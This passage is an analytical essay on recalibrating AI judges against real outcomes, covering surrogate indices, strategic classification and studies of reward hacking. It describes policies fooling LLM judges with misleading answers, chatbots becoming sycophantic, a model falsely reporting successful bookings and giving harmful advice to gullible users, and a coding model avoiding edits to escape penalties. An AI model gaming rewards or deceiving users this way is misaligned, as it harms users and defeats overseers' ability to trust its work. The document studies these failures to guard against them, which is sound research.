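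Padding breaks the surrogacy assumption. An experiment would correctly find that the instruction to pad adds 4 to length. The weight on length, estimated from the older records, is 0.5, so the index predicts a gain of 2 when there is none. Randomising the treatment does not help if the weights still come from passive records. Athey and colleagues also prove that these two data sets alone can never reveal such a failure, so someone has to observe the real outcome in at least some experiments.

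They recommend using several measures at once. In their example, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait produces clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website removes part of the error, because clickbait increases that time less than it increases clicks. The software team could likewise combine the judge's score with the results of hidden tests and the number of fixes in the first three days.

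The index can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme with nine years of results from four sites in California. They estimated the long-term effects at one site, Riverside, without using its long-term outcomes or the other three sites' records of who had received training. An index built on the first six quarters gave estimates close to the real effects, with standard errors for employment 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. Early employment is a plausible cause of later employment, and nobody was running the programme to raise the index, whereas an agent trained on f would be optimised to raise f.

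Operators with enough long experiments can learn the weights from those experiments instead of from observational data. For each past experiment, they record how much the change moved the quick measure and the slow outcome, then fit the relation between the two effects. The workshop participants broadly preferred this approach to using observational data, which they expected to be biased. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, the music service, where several observational methods, some with rich statistical controls, often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

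*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) develops such a method for combining several quick measures into one. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, adds a rule, applied at Netflix, for weighting the quick measure and the real target when an experiment records both. The target should get more weight when the experiment measures it more precisely, and the quick measure should get more when it has performed better in past experiments.

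Small experiments can bring the old correlation back. In the padding example, suppose the team compares two random groups of answers that it treated identically. By chance, one group will be slightly more informative, so it will be longer and have better outcomes. Across many such comparisons, the slope between the two differences is 0.5, as in the passive data. With 100 answers per group, experiments that typically change length by only 0.1 through padding give a slope of 0.40. If they typically change it by 1, the slope is 0.02, close to the true value of 0. The team therefore needs large experiments or strong changes. It can also measure the effect on length in a random half of the answers and the effect on outcomes in the other half, so that the same chance differences don't affect both measurements.

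The weights also depend on which experiments the team has run. Suppose half of them padded the answers, adding 2 to length and nothing to the outcome, and half made the answers more informative, adding 1 to each. A line fitted through the origin to predict outcome from length has a slope of 0.2. That is too high for padding, which is worth nothing, and too low for added information, which is worth 1 per unit of length. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate index performs well only for experiments of the same class. One described a form of "metric gaming" that closely fits the definition of causal Goodhart. A company finds that people who are active after seven days are also active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. The seven-day measure rises but no longer predicts activity after 60 days.

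### Which outcomes the team should collect

Collecting more passive outcomes does not fix causal error. Another 10,000 records of ordinary changes would only make the estimate of the misleading slope more precise. Outcomes recorded after the agent adapts correct the average forecast, and pooling them with earlier outcomes also weakens the reward for padding. These later outcomes remove the reward completely only under conditions like those of Bechavod and colleagues. Outcomes from randomised changes to a feature show its causal effect, even if a hidden cause affects both the feature and the outcome.

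The team could feasibly run such an experiment. Suppose its records show that 85% of changes with long explanations have survived, compared with 75% of those with short ones. The team could have the agent write a long and a short explanation for each change, pick one at random, and decide whether to merge without regard to the explanation. With 250 merged changes in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of ten percentage points. At 200 merged changes a month, this would take two and a half months, plus a final 30-day wait. The team could also independently randomise other features of the same changes, such as the tone of the comments, to avoid a separate wait for each feature.

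The team can also learn from changes to its own scoring rule. Horowitz and Rosenfeld mention work by Harris and colleagues (2022) that uses published scoring rules as instruments, which are outside influences that affect an outcome only through the feature being studied. In the padding example, suppose the operator rewards length in randomly chosen weeks and the agent responds by adding 4 units. The outcome does not change, so the estimated effect of length is 0/4 = 0. This works only if the rule affects nothing else that matters for the outcome. If the agent also spends less effort on the code in those weeks, the estimate will wrongly attribute the damage to length.

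If explanation length turns out to have no effect, the team should stop rewarding it in training. The team can still use it to predict whether finished changes will survive, as long as the agent has no reason to pad. If the judge's own score rises with length, deleting length from the calibration map will not be enough. The team would have to hide the explanation from the judge, or retrain the judge to give the same score to pairs with the same code but different explanations.

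This covers only the features the team thought to vary. Training may produce another one that raises the score, such as a certain way of naming variables, and the experiment on explanations will give no information about it.

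## Adversarial error, or work made to win the score

The experiment on explanation length tests one feature that the team chose, whereas adversarial error starts with a search for any feature that raises the score. A vendor that wants its changes merged may search deliberately. A training process may also search without intent, by reinforcing whatever the judge scored highly. We assume here that the outcome measure stays reliable, meaning that nobody tampers with the record of reversions and no trick keeps bad code from being reverted for 30 days.

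### How an opponent uses the other three failures

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise.

The bias covers whatever the judge systematically favours, such as length or flattery. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias. Outcome labels measure the bias in existing work, so a correction based on them is soon out of date if training can raise the bias further.

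Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversarial error as arising through the other kinds of error, with no mechanism of its own. In the sub-case they link to Campbell's law, an agent with its own aims selects its work knowing which metric the regulator will use, as the vendor with the paid library did. The psychologist Donald Campbell had observed that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it. In a "normal cobra effect", the regulator rewards the metric, and the agent changes a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. This is causal failure by metric manipulation. If nobody had varied that feature before, no number of old outcome labels will contain information about it. In a "non-causal cobra effect", the agent only selects harder on the metric, which produces extremal errors or enlarges regressional ones.

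In the earlier model, quality and noise both have a variance of 1, so the calibration map halves every score. For the regressional version, suppose the agent writes 100 wordings of the same change and submits only the one that scores highest. If the judge's noise is independent across wordings, this raises the score by 2.51 on average without improving quality, and the calibrated estimate of quality rises by 1.25.

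Refitting works well against this trick if the agent uses it on every change. The refitted map subtracts the 2.51, and because the largest of 100 noise terms varies much less than a single one, the correlation between score and quality rises from 0.71 to 0.92. The error returns if the agent uses the trick on only some changes, or moves to 10,000 wordings after the refit.

### What a slow correction costs

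When the team trains its agent on the judge's scores and refits the judge on outcomes, the two processes follow each other in a cycle:

1. The team puts a refitted judge into use.
2. The agent's training finds a weakness in it, and a growing share of changes exploits that weakness.
3. Scores rise, and the team merges these changes.
4. After 30 days the first outcomes arrive, and they are worse than the map predicted.
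5. The team collects enough outcomes to refit the judge, and training starts to find the next weakness.

Let D be the number of days from the first exploiting change to the refit, and r the share of changes to which the trick spreads each day. The team merges m changes a day, and the trick adds h to a change's chance of reversion. On day t, a share r × t of the changes uses the trick, so

extra reversions per cycle = m × h × r × D² / 2

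until the trick is in every change. From then on, each further day costs m × h. The table assumes 200 merged changes a month and a trick that reduces survival from the predicted 80% to 50%.

| Spread of the trick per day | Refit after 10 days | Refit after 20 days | Refit after 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 percentage points | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 percentage points | 10 | 30 | 70 |

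While the trick is still spreading, doubling the speed doubles the loss, and doubling the delay quadruples it. The team's delay is probably about 40 days, because it has to wait 30 days and then gather enough labels. Without refitting, a trick that has spread to every change causes 80 extra reversions in 40 days. If a new weakness replaces each one the team closes, refitting avoids 80% of that loss with the slowest agent but only about 12% with the fastest.

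Repeated refitting may eventually leave no weaknesses to exploit, though. Over-optimisation generally shrank over the four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' study, which gives some support for refitting, but their labels arrived immediately.

### A game in which the evaluator moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant knows the rule and may change an input x into x′ at a cost c(x, x′), choosing the x′ that maximises

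f(x′) − c(x, x′).

"Strategic Classification" describes a game between Jury, which accepts or rejects an input, and Contestant, who can change the input beforehand at a cost. Jury wants its decision to be right about the original input. In the paper's example, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so parents could fill the attic with unread books before an admissions decision. Acceptance raises Contestant's payoff from −1 to 1, so Contestant gains from any change that wins acceptance and costs less than 2.

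Suppose the honest scores of code changes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a change is good exactly when its honest score is at least 70, and each point of padding lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1. Suppose also that the agent can profitably add up to 20 points. With the threshold at 70, bad changes with honest scores between 50 and 70 are accepted, which is 20% of all changes. If the team moves the threshold to 90, only changes with honest scores of at least 70 can reach it, and every decision is right again. However, a good change with an honest score of 75 now needs 15 points of padding to be accepted.

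Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can learn a nearly optimal threshold of this kind when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that the cost of a move is a number that depends only on the new state minus a number that depends only on the old one. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

They also tested the method on 7,076 tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the tips were spam, and they simulated how the spammers would respond, using a cost function based on what a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link from an advertisement loses revenue, for example, whereas adding words costs very little. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

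A coding agent can also add words with almost no effort. If a trick can raise any change's score from 0 to 100 with less effort than acceptance is worth, no threshold separates good changes from bad ones. The team would have to score something that is hard to fake, such as results on hidden tests.

Keeping the judge secret is a weak defence. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a rule leaks, and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models contestants who must estimate the rule from samples. An agent in training receives thousands of such samples directly from the judge.

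### When refitting settles and when it cycles

A team that doesn't know how far the agent will raise a score can still adjust its threshold as it observes outcomes. In the example, the threshold starts at 70, and the agent lifts changes from between 50 and 70 up to it. These turn out badly, so the team moves the threshold just above them, and the agent lifts changes to the new threshold. This repeats until the threshold reaches 80, where the team stops refitting. The changes lifted to 80 started between 60 and 80, and half of them are good, so rejecting them would cause as many errors as accepting them.

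| How the team sets the threshold | Threshold | Bad changes accepted, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the response | 70 | 20% |
| It refits until nothing changes | 80 | 10% |
| It anticipates the response | 90 | 0% |

Even the halfway result is fragile. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that a one-dimensional model like this one has no stable threshold if some randomly chosen contestants respond perfectly and the rest don't respond at all. Suppose one change in ten comes from a programmer who ignores the judge. As the threshold approaches 80, it wrongly rejects the programmers' good changes that score between 70 and 80, while the agent's changes have all left that range. The best refit then drops the threshold back to 70, and it starts rising again. If the team raises the threshold one point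 per monthly refit, each cycle takes about 11 months. The threshold swings over a slightly wider range if only 1% of changes come from people who ignore the judge.

Jagadeesan and colleagues don't think real populations respond so precisely. In a field experiment in Kenya that they cite, people who saw a rule's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but with much variation. Under mild conditions, if contestants aim at the threshold with some random error, a locally stable rule exists for any mixture of responders and non-responders. An agent that samples its answers is probably closer to this noisy case. But stability only means that small refits no longer improve the rule on the data it produces. The threshold of 80 was stable, yet it still accepted half of the bad changes that gaming had got past the threshold of 70.

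As Horowitz and Rosenfeld note, anticipation takes only one step if the team knows exactly how the agent will respond and the response leaves the outcomes unchanged. If the team doesn't know how the agent will respond, it has to learn by trying different rules. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner that does this and compares its loss with that of the best fixed rule, accounting for how agents would have responded to that rule. Each trial takes the software team at least 30 days.

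Reacting can also be better than anticipating if the evaluator is fast enough. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) describes a spam filter that retrains every few hours while spammers adapt once a week. The spammers have to plan for the filter's reaction, and may hold back because overusing a trick makes the filter discount it. In the paper's regression example, if the true weights have length 1 and contestants can shift their features by up to 2 units, the evaluator's avoidable loss is 0.40 when it anticipates and 0.25 when it reacts quickly. The contestants also do better when it reacts quickly. The software team can't get this benefit with a 30-day outcome unless its agent adapts even more slowly.

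### Policies trained against LLM judges

Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) trained two small language models on grade-school mathematics problems, with an LLM judge's verdict as the only reward. Wang measured accuracy separately, using correct answers that the judge did not see, so the measurement did not depend on the judge's verdict. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, on 200 problems held out from training.

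| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Correct answers, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

No combination of judge and policy improved average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one. The judge is therefore not the only reason the smaller policy failed to improve.

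Wang had rescaled each judge's output beforehand with a logistic map fitted on answers from before training. This did not prevent the exploitation because such a map leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. Before training, the judges already accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers at Wang's threshold, and training made such answers more common.

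The exploitation also took only about 13 to 49 training steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 scored answers, to raise the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers 30% of the way from its initial value to 100%. A coding agent can collect that many scores long before the first 30-day outcome arrives, so the trick may be in every change from the day the team deploys the agent, which is worse than the bottom row of the delay table.

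*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Meta, used larger models and tasks without a checkable answer. Its "gold standard" was gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model that graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these grades. Some judges gave a score directly, and others first reasoned the way gpt-oss-120b had. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

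Every policy trained against a direct judge eventually hacked it. The judge's scores approached the maximum while the large model's grades fell, and a bigger judge only delayed this. A judge's agreement with the large model before training poorly predicted how the large model would grade the trained policy. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8. Rubrics written by the large model raised this to 89.7, but policies still hacked the judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9, yet a policy trained against it earned very high grades from the large model.

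Those grades were undeserved. They rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, and when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Instead, it wrote answers that misled the judge about what the task allowed and included claims that they were good. The large model still missed this pattern after the researchers rewrote its grading instructions to target it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy also scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 39.1% on the hard prompts, where a policy trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs scored 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3.

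Refitting the small judge on the large model's grades would not have corrected this, because the trick worked on both. The gold standard was another judge rather than an outcome. A user who had asked for an essay would have noticed at once that they hadn't received one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checks trained policies with a panel of three judges from different model families. A panel can give a warning well before 30 days have passed, but the Arena-Hard results show that a trick can work on more than one family.

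Raychev and colleagues' judges did better without reasoning, but their large evaluator did not reason either, whereas the one at Yale and Meta did. Perhaps a judge leads to higher grades when it works the same way as the evaluator that gives them. Consistent with this, reasoning judges that had not learned from the Yale and Meta evaluator's own reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking.

Gaming doesn't require retraining the policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that only rewrote a model's instructions, yet filled every explanation with vocabulary the judge rewarded. The paper also shows that correcting a judge on a small sample can mislead. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on all 54 repositories.

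Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests whether one can predict before training which loopholes a policy will exploit. In one run, a policy that had not been seeded with the loopholes used them only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit them. An operator could therefore search an agent's existing work for rare answers that the judge overrates, and correct for them before training makes them common.

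### Do honest outcomes expose every trick?

If outcomes are recorded honestly, a trick will often show up in them sooner or later. A trick that makes code fail, and that the agent uses in half of its changes, will be obvious in the first month of outcomes, and refitting can then remove most of the reward for it. Bechavod and colleagues showed that an operator can learn from agents' responses which features matter. The claim that recalibration does little against gaming is therefore too strong for common tricks and slow agents.

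However, recalibration can correct for the trick only if the trick affects Y. The vendor's changes may work perfectly and survive for years while making the software more dependent on the vendor's paid library. The 30-day record is accurate, but it does not measure that harm, so more labels would not help.

The trick also has to recur often enough for the team to learn it. Suppose 20 tricks each appear in 1% of changes, and each cuts the survival rate of those changes from 80% to 50%. Overall survival falls to 74%, which the team would probably notice within two months. But the team needs about 16 labelled examples of a trick for an 80% chance of detecting its effect, and with 200 merged changes a month, it gets only two examples of each. Identifying the cause would take eight months, even if the team already knew which feature to look at. If the agent's training moves on to new tricks faster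 than that, the agent will have dropped each trick before the team can correct for it.

Finally, the correction has to come early enough to prevent the damage. A vendor could submit excellent changes for a year, so that the refitted map predicts 95% survival for its work, and then submit one that copies customer data to an outside server. The outcome record would expose that change, but only after the vendor had the data.

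## When the outcome measure becomes the target

Some tricks raise the outcome measure itself, unlike the vendor's paid library, which does not show up in the outcome record. Recalibration then makes the problem worse, because the refitted evaluator favours the trick and training on its scores produces more of it.

### One unit of quality or two of pleasing

Suppose that each piece of work has two features, quality and pleasing. Pleasing stands for anything that improves the recorded outcome without serving the goal. In a chatbot it might be flattery. In the software team's repository it might be code that catches every error and hides it, so that nobody notices a fault within 30 days but later maintenance becomes harder. Let

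goal = quality − 0.5 × pleasing,

outcome = quality + pleasing.

The team's first judge scores quality but not pleasing, so it predicts outcomes imperfectly. The team refits it by regressing outcomes on both features. Each feature gets a weight of 1, so the recalibrated evaluator predicts every outcome exactly.

The team then trains its agent on the scores. The agent has a budget of 2 for each change. A unit of quality uses 2 of that budget, and a unit of pleasing uses 1.

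| Evaluator | What the agent produces | Score | Outcome | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pleasing | 1 unit of quality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 2 units of pleasing | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The recalibrated evaluator passes every calibration check. Its residuals are zero for both the old and the new agent's changes, and in every part of the score range, because they are calculated without reference to the goal. An audit would even lead the team to favour the wrong evaluator. The first judge predicts an outcome of 0 for the new agent's changes, but the real outcome is 2, so the team would conclude that the first judge needed refitting.

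Some of the harm appears without any training. Suppose that quality and pleasing are independent across existing changes, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the team merges the best-scoring of 100 changes. The winner's goal value averages 2.51 with the first judge and 0.89 with the recalibrated evaluator. The recalibrated evaluator still does better than a random choice because outcome and goal have a correlation of 0.32 among existing changes. Training pushes the goal value below zero because the agent can produce pleasing without quality.

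This harm requires either a map that includes pleasing as a feature or a retrained judge. Remapping the first judge's scores alone would not cause it. The updates that can cause the harm are also the ones that can improve the team's choices.

The agent switches to pleasing once the evaluator's weight on it exceeds 0.5, because one unit of budget produces either half a unit of quality or a whole unit of pleasing. Whether recalibration hurts therefore depends on the evaluator's initial weight. If the team refits an evaluator from 0.3 to 1, it becomes harmful because the agent switches to pleasing. Refitting one from 1.5 to 1 moves it closer to the goal, but the weight is still above 0.5, so the agent's behavior doesn't change.

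### Evaluators fitted to users' reactions

The closest real case comes from Meta, whose chatbot users can leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on an answer. About one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator with 8 billion parameters on a million examples to predict which answers would get one. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had directly trained to earn hearts. The average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of live tests, so the evaluator ranked the new versions in nearly the right order.

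Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy on evaluators for helpfulness, safety and hearts, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, compared with the version that gave hearts no weight. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone also became more effusive. With too much optimization, the policy ended its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they close a conversation.

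As in the invented example, the evaluator was accurate about the outcome and the outcome improved, but something else the developer wanted got worse. The damage was milder, though. Helpfulness and safety stayed in the reward, and at the lower weight Han and colleagues found only a minimal loss of helpfulness. Some users presumably prefer a warmer chatbot, and if so, part of the increase in hearts is a real benefit.

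The evaluator also gave low scores to some proper refusals of unsafe requests, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias. More data on hearts would not have helped either, because the evaluator already predicted accurately which answers get them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure in ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users don't rate the answers a model writes during training, so OpenAI presumably trained a predictor on their ratings. That predictor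 would be an evaluator trained on outcomes, but the account does not describe this step.

Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, finished the release on 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw the update three days later.

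The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had been pushing the model towards good ratings. No test before the release measured sycophancy. The case is weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and brought in newer data.

### Policies trained on the outcome itself

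In other experiments, researchers trained a policy directly on the outcome, so there was no evaluator to recalibrate. The results are still relevant because a perfectly recalibrated evaluator would give exactly the same rewards as the outcome measure.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. After training, the model often reported that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talk about a temptation such as drug use and give good ratings when the model encourages it. Although the model had started with safety training, within a few rounds it was encouraging users to give in.

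The researchers then made only 2% of these users gullible enough to reward harmful advice. Training still produced a model that gave those users harmful advice and behaved properly with everyone else. This model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Checks on averages would probably miss the problem too. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no gullible users, and any it did include would have given good ratings.

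Two attempted repairs had limited success. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the results show how training on feedback that a model can game affects its behavior, but not how much real feedback can be gamed.

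In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over a simulated audience of 20 personas. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, the audience chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. The table shows results for models also trained to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o identified the false or misleading messages.

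| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's headline figures are relative increases, and the absolute changes are smaller. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about one more pitch in 300. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience's approval does not always make a model less truthful. The gains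 in approval seem to be real, since people who compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Work that escapes measurement

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in a live test this training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Edit retention is close to the software team's outcome measure, but it is measured over a much shorter period. The developers turn users' reactions into rewards for training the policy and do not describe refitting a separate judge.

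The developers describe two ways in which the model gamed the reward, both of which avoided getting a bad outcome recorded. At first, the training system discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly. A discarded example carried no penalty, so training reinforced broken tool calls on tasks where the model was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

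Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain, and that each hack then serves as a bug report. This is convincing for failures that users notice within the hour or so that Composer usually waits for feedback, but less so for code that works today and is hard to maintain next year. The software team's measure has the same gap as Composer's, because an agent that avoids every difficult task has few changes for anyone to revert.

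American job training centres were avoiding measurement in this way decades earlier. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a federal programme in which the Department of Labor judged more than 600 local centres by their trainees' outcomes and gave successful centres larger budgets. The goal was to raise the skills and long-run earnings of people who had trouble finding work. The main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. Here officials revised the outcome measure itself, several times:

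1. In the predecessor programme, centres decided when to close a case. Some kept trainees without jobs on their books for two or three years after the last contact.
2. The new programme, created by a 1982 law, required a centre to close any case after 90 days without services. Centres then closed the cases of employed trainees at once, waited up to 90 days for the others to find work, and closed the remaining cases at the deadline. If they had had to report on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.
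3. In 1990 the department began to measure employment three months after a case closed. In a survey, nine of eleven administrators said that their staff started to monitor trainees until that date. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, and staff pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. None of the centres stayed in touch afterwards.
4. From 2000, under a new law, the department followed trainees for six months, compared their earnings before and after training, and surveyed their satisfaction.

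Courty and Marschke, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that manipulating dates hurt the programme's true goal. The centres that did it most produced the smallest gains in earnings, perhaps because it took staff time away from training.

Courty and Marschke are still fairly optimistic, because officials learned from each round of gaming and improved the measure. But they argue that nobody can tell in advance how easily people will game a measure, even if it has correlated highly with the goal. This objection applies to Meta's choice of hearts. Han and colleagues chose them partly because new users who left more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. That pattern dates from before anyone had trained a policy to earn hearts.

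In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) propose checking how the association between a measure and the goal changes when an organisation introduces the measure. The software team could have engineers assess a sample of code changes before and after it starts training on survival, then check whether survival predicts their assessments less well afterwards.

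### Do later outcomes close the gap?

The team could keep recalibrating but choose an outcome that arrives later or is harder to fake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed that model's failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. One chatbot learned from ratings the shoppers gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out what they had bought. In one version of the experiment, the researchers fitted a reward model to each set of ratings and trained the chatbot on it, which allows a direct comparison of evaluators fitted to early and later outcomes. Satisfaction rose during training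 with both kinds of rating, but the real benefit to shoppers rose only with the later ratings and fell below zero with the immediate ones.

The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people. They had trained both directly on the simulated ratings, without a separate reward model. In the table, buying a product that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1, buying nothing has 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product has 1.

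| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots get practically equal immediate ratings, so collecting more of those ratings would never have revealed the difference between them. In this task, waiting for a better outcome measure solved most of the problem.

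However, the task suited the method well. Buyers learned soon after the purchase whether the product had the required feature, which largely determined the utility. During training, the results came from a simulator that the chatbot could not influence. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have gone uncorrected, much as the filtered booking model did.

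Recalibrating on a later outcome can work even if that outcome does not match the goal exactly. In the quality-and-pleasing example, suppose that some hidden errors come to light within 90 days, so that the weight of pleasing in the outcome falls from 1 to 0.4. This is below the switching point of 0.5, so an agent trained on the refitted evaluator goes back to producing quality. But if the agent finds a way to hide errors with half the effort, the switching point drops to 0.25, and the agent produces four units of pleasing, with an outcome of 1.6 and a goal value of −2. The less effort the tricks take, the better the outcome measure has to be, and the team does not know in advance how much effort they will take.

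The job training programme is a harder test of the reply. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used a randomised trial at 16 centres to measure how much the programme changed people's earnings and employment. They divided the men and the women into 43 overlapping groups, by characteristics such as education and recent work, and checked whether groups with better outcome measures had also gained more from the programme.

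In 31 of 32 comparisons, the measure explained less than 10% of the variation in gains, and in 20 of them the relationship was negative, though seldom statistically significant. Measures taken three months after a case closed usually predicted gains less well than measures taken on the day it closed. There were exceptions. For example, men's employment after three months predicted their long-run earnings gains somewhat better than their employment at closing did.

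A likely reason is that both measures record whether someone has a job, not whether the training helped them get it. A person who would have found work anyway counts as a success on either date. Gaming of the three-month measure is an unlikely reason, because the trial enrolled people before the department switched to it. The before-and-after comparison of 2000 came closer to measuring the effect of training, but earnings tend to dip just before people enrol and would usually have risen without any training. The software team has the same problem with easy tasks, where changes survive for both 30 and 90 days.

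The trial is limited evidence on this point because its estimates of each group's gains were imprecise, which would make any measure look like a poor predictor. Heckman and colleagues also could not test whether the measures made staff work harder.

Waiting also makes the evaluator harder to fit. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays with the chatbot, can be much harder to model than hearts. One answer has little influence on whether someone is still using a product months later, so each label contains little information about that answer. With a 90-day outcome, the software team would also need about 100 days to correct a trick instead of 40, and the slowest-spreading trick considered earlier would cause 100 extra reversions per cycle instead of 16.

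A later outcome can also reward a policy for changing the user. In one setting that Williams and colleagues tested, a simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, acts on the answer, and then rates the chatbot. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so training on these later ratings made the advice worse by teaching the model to play down the risks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but it may be true of a minority of users. Some researchers expect manipulation to become more serious when training rewards effects over longer periods. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was too unstable at that length to settle the question.

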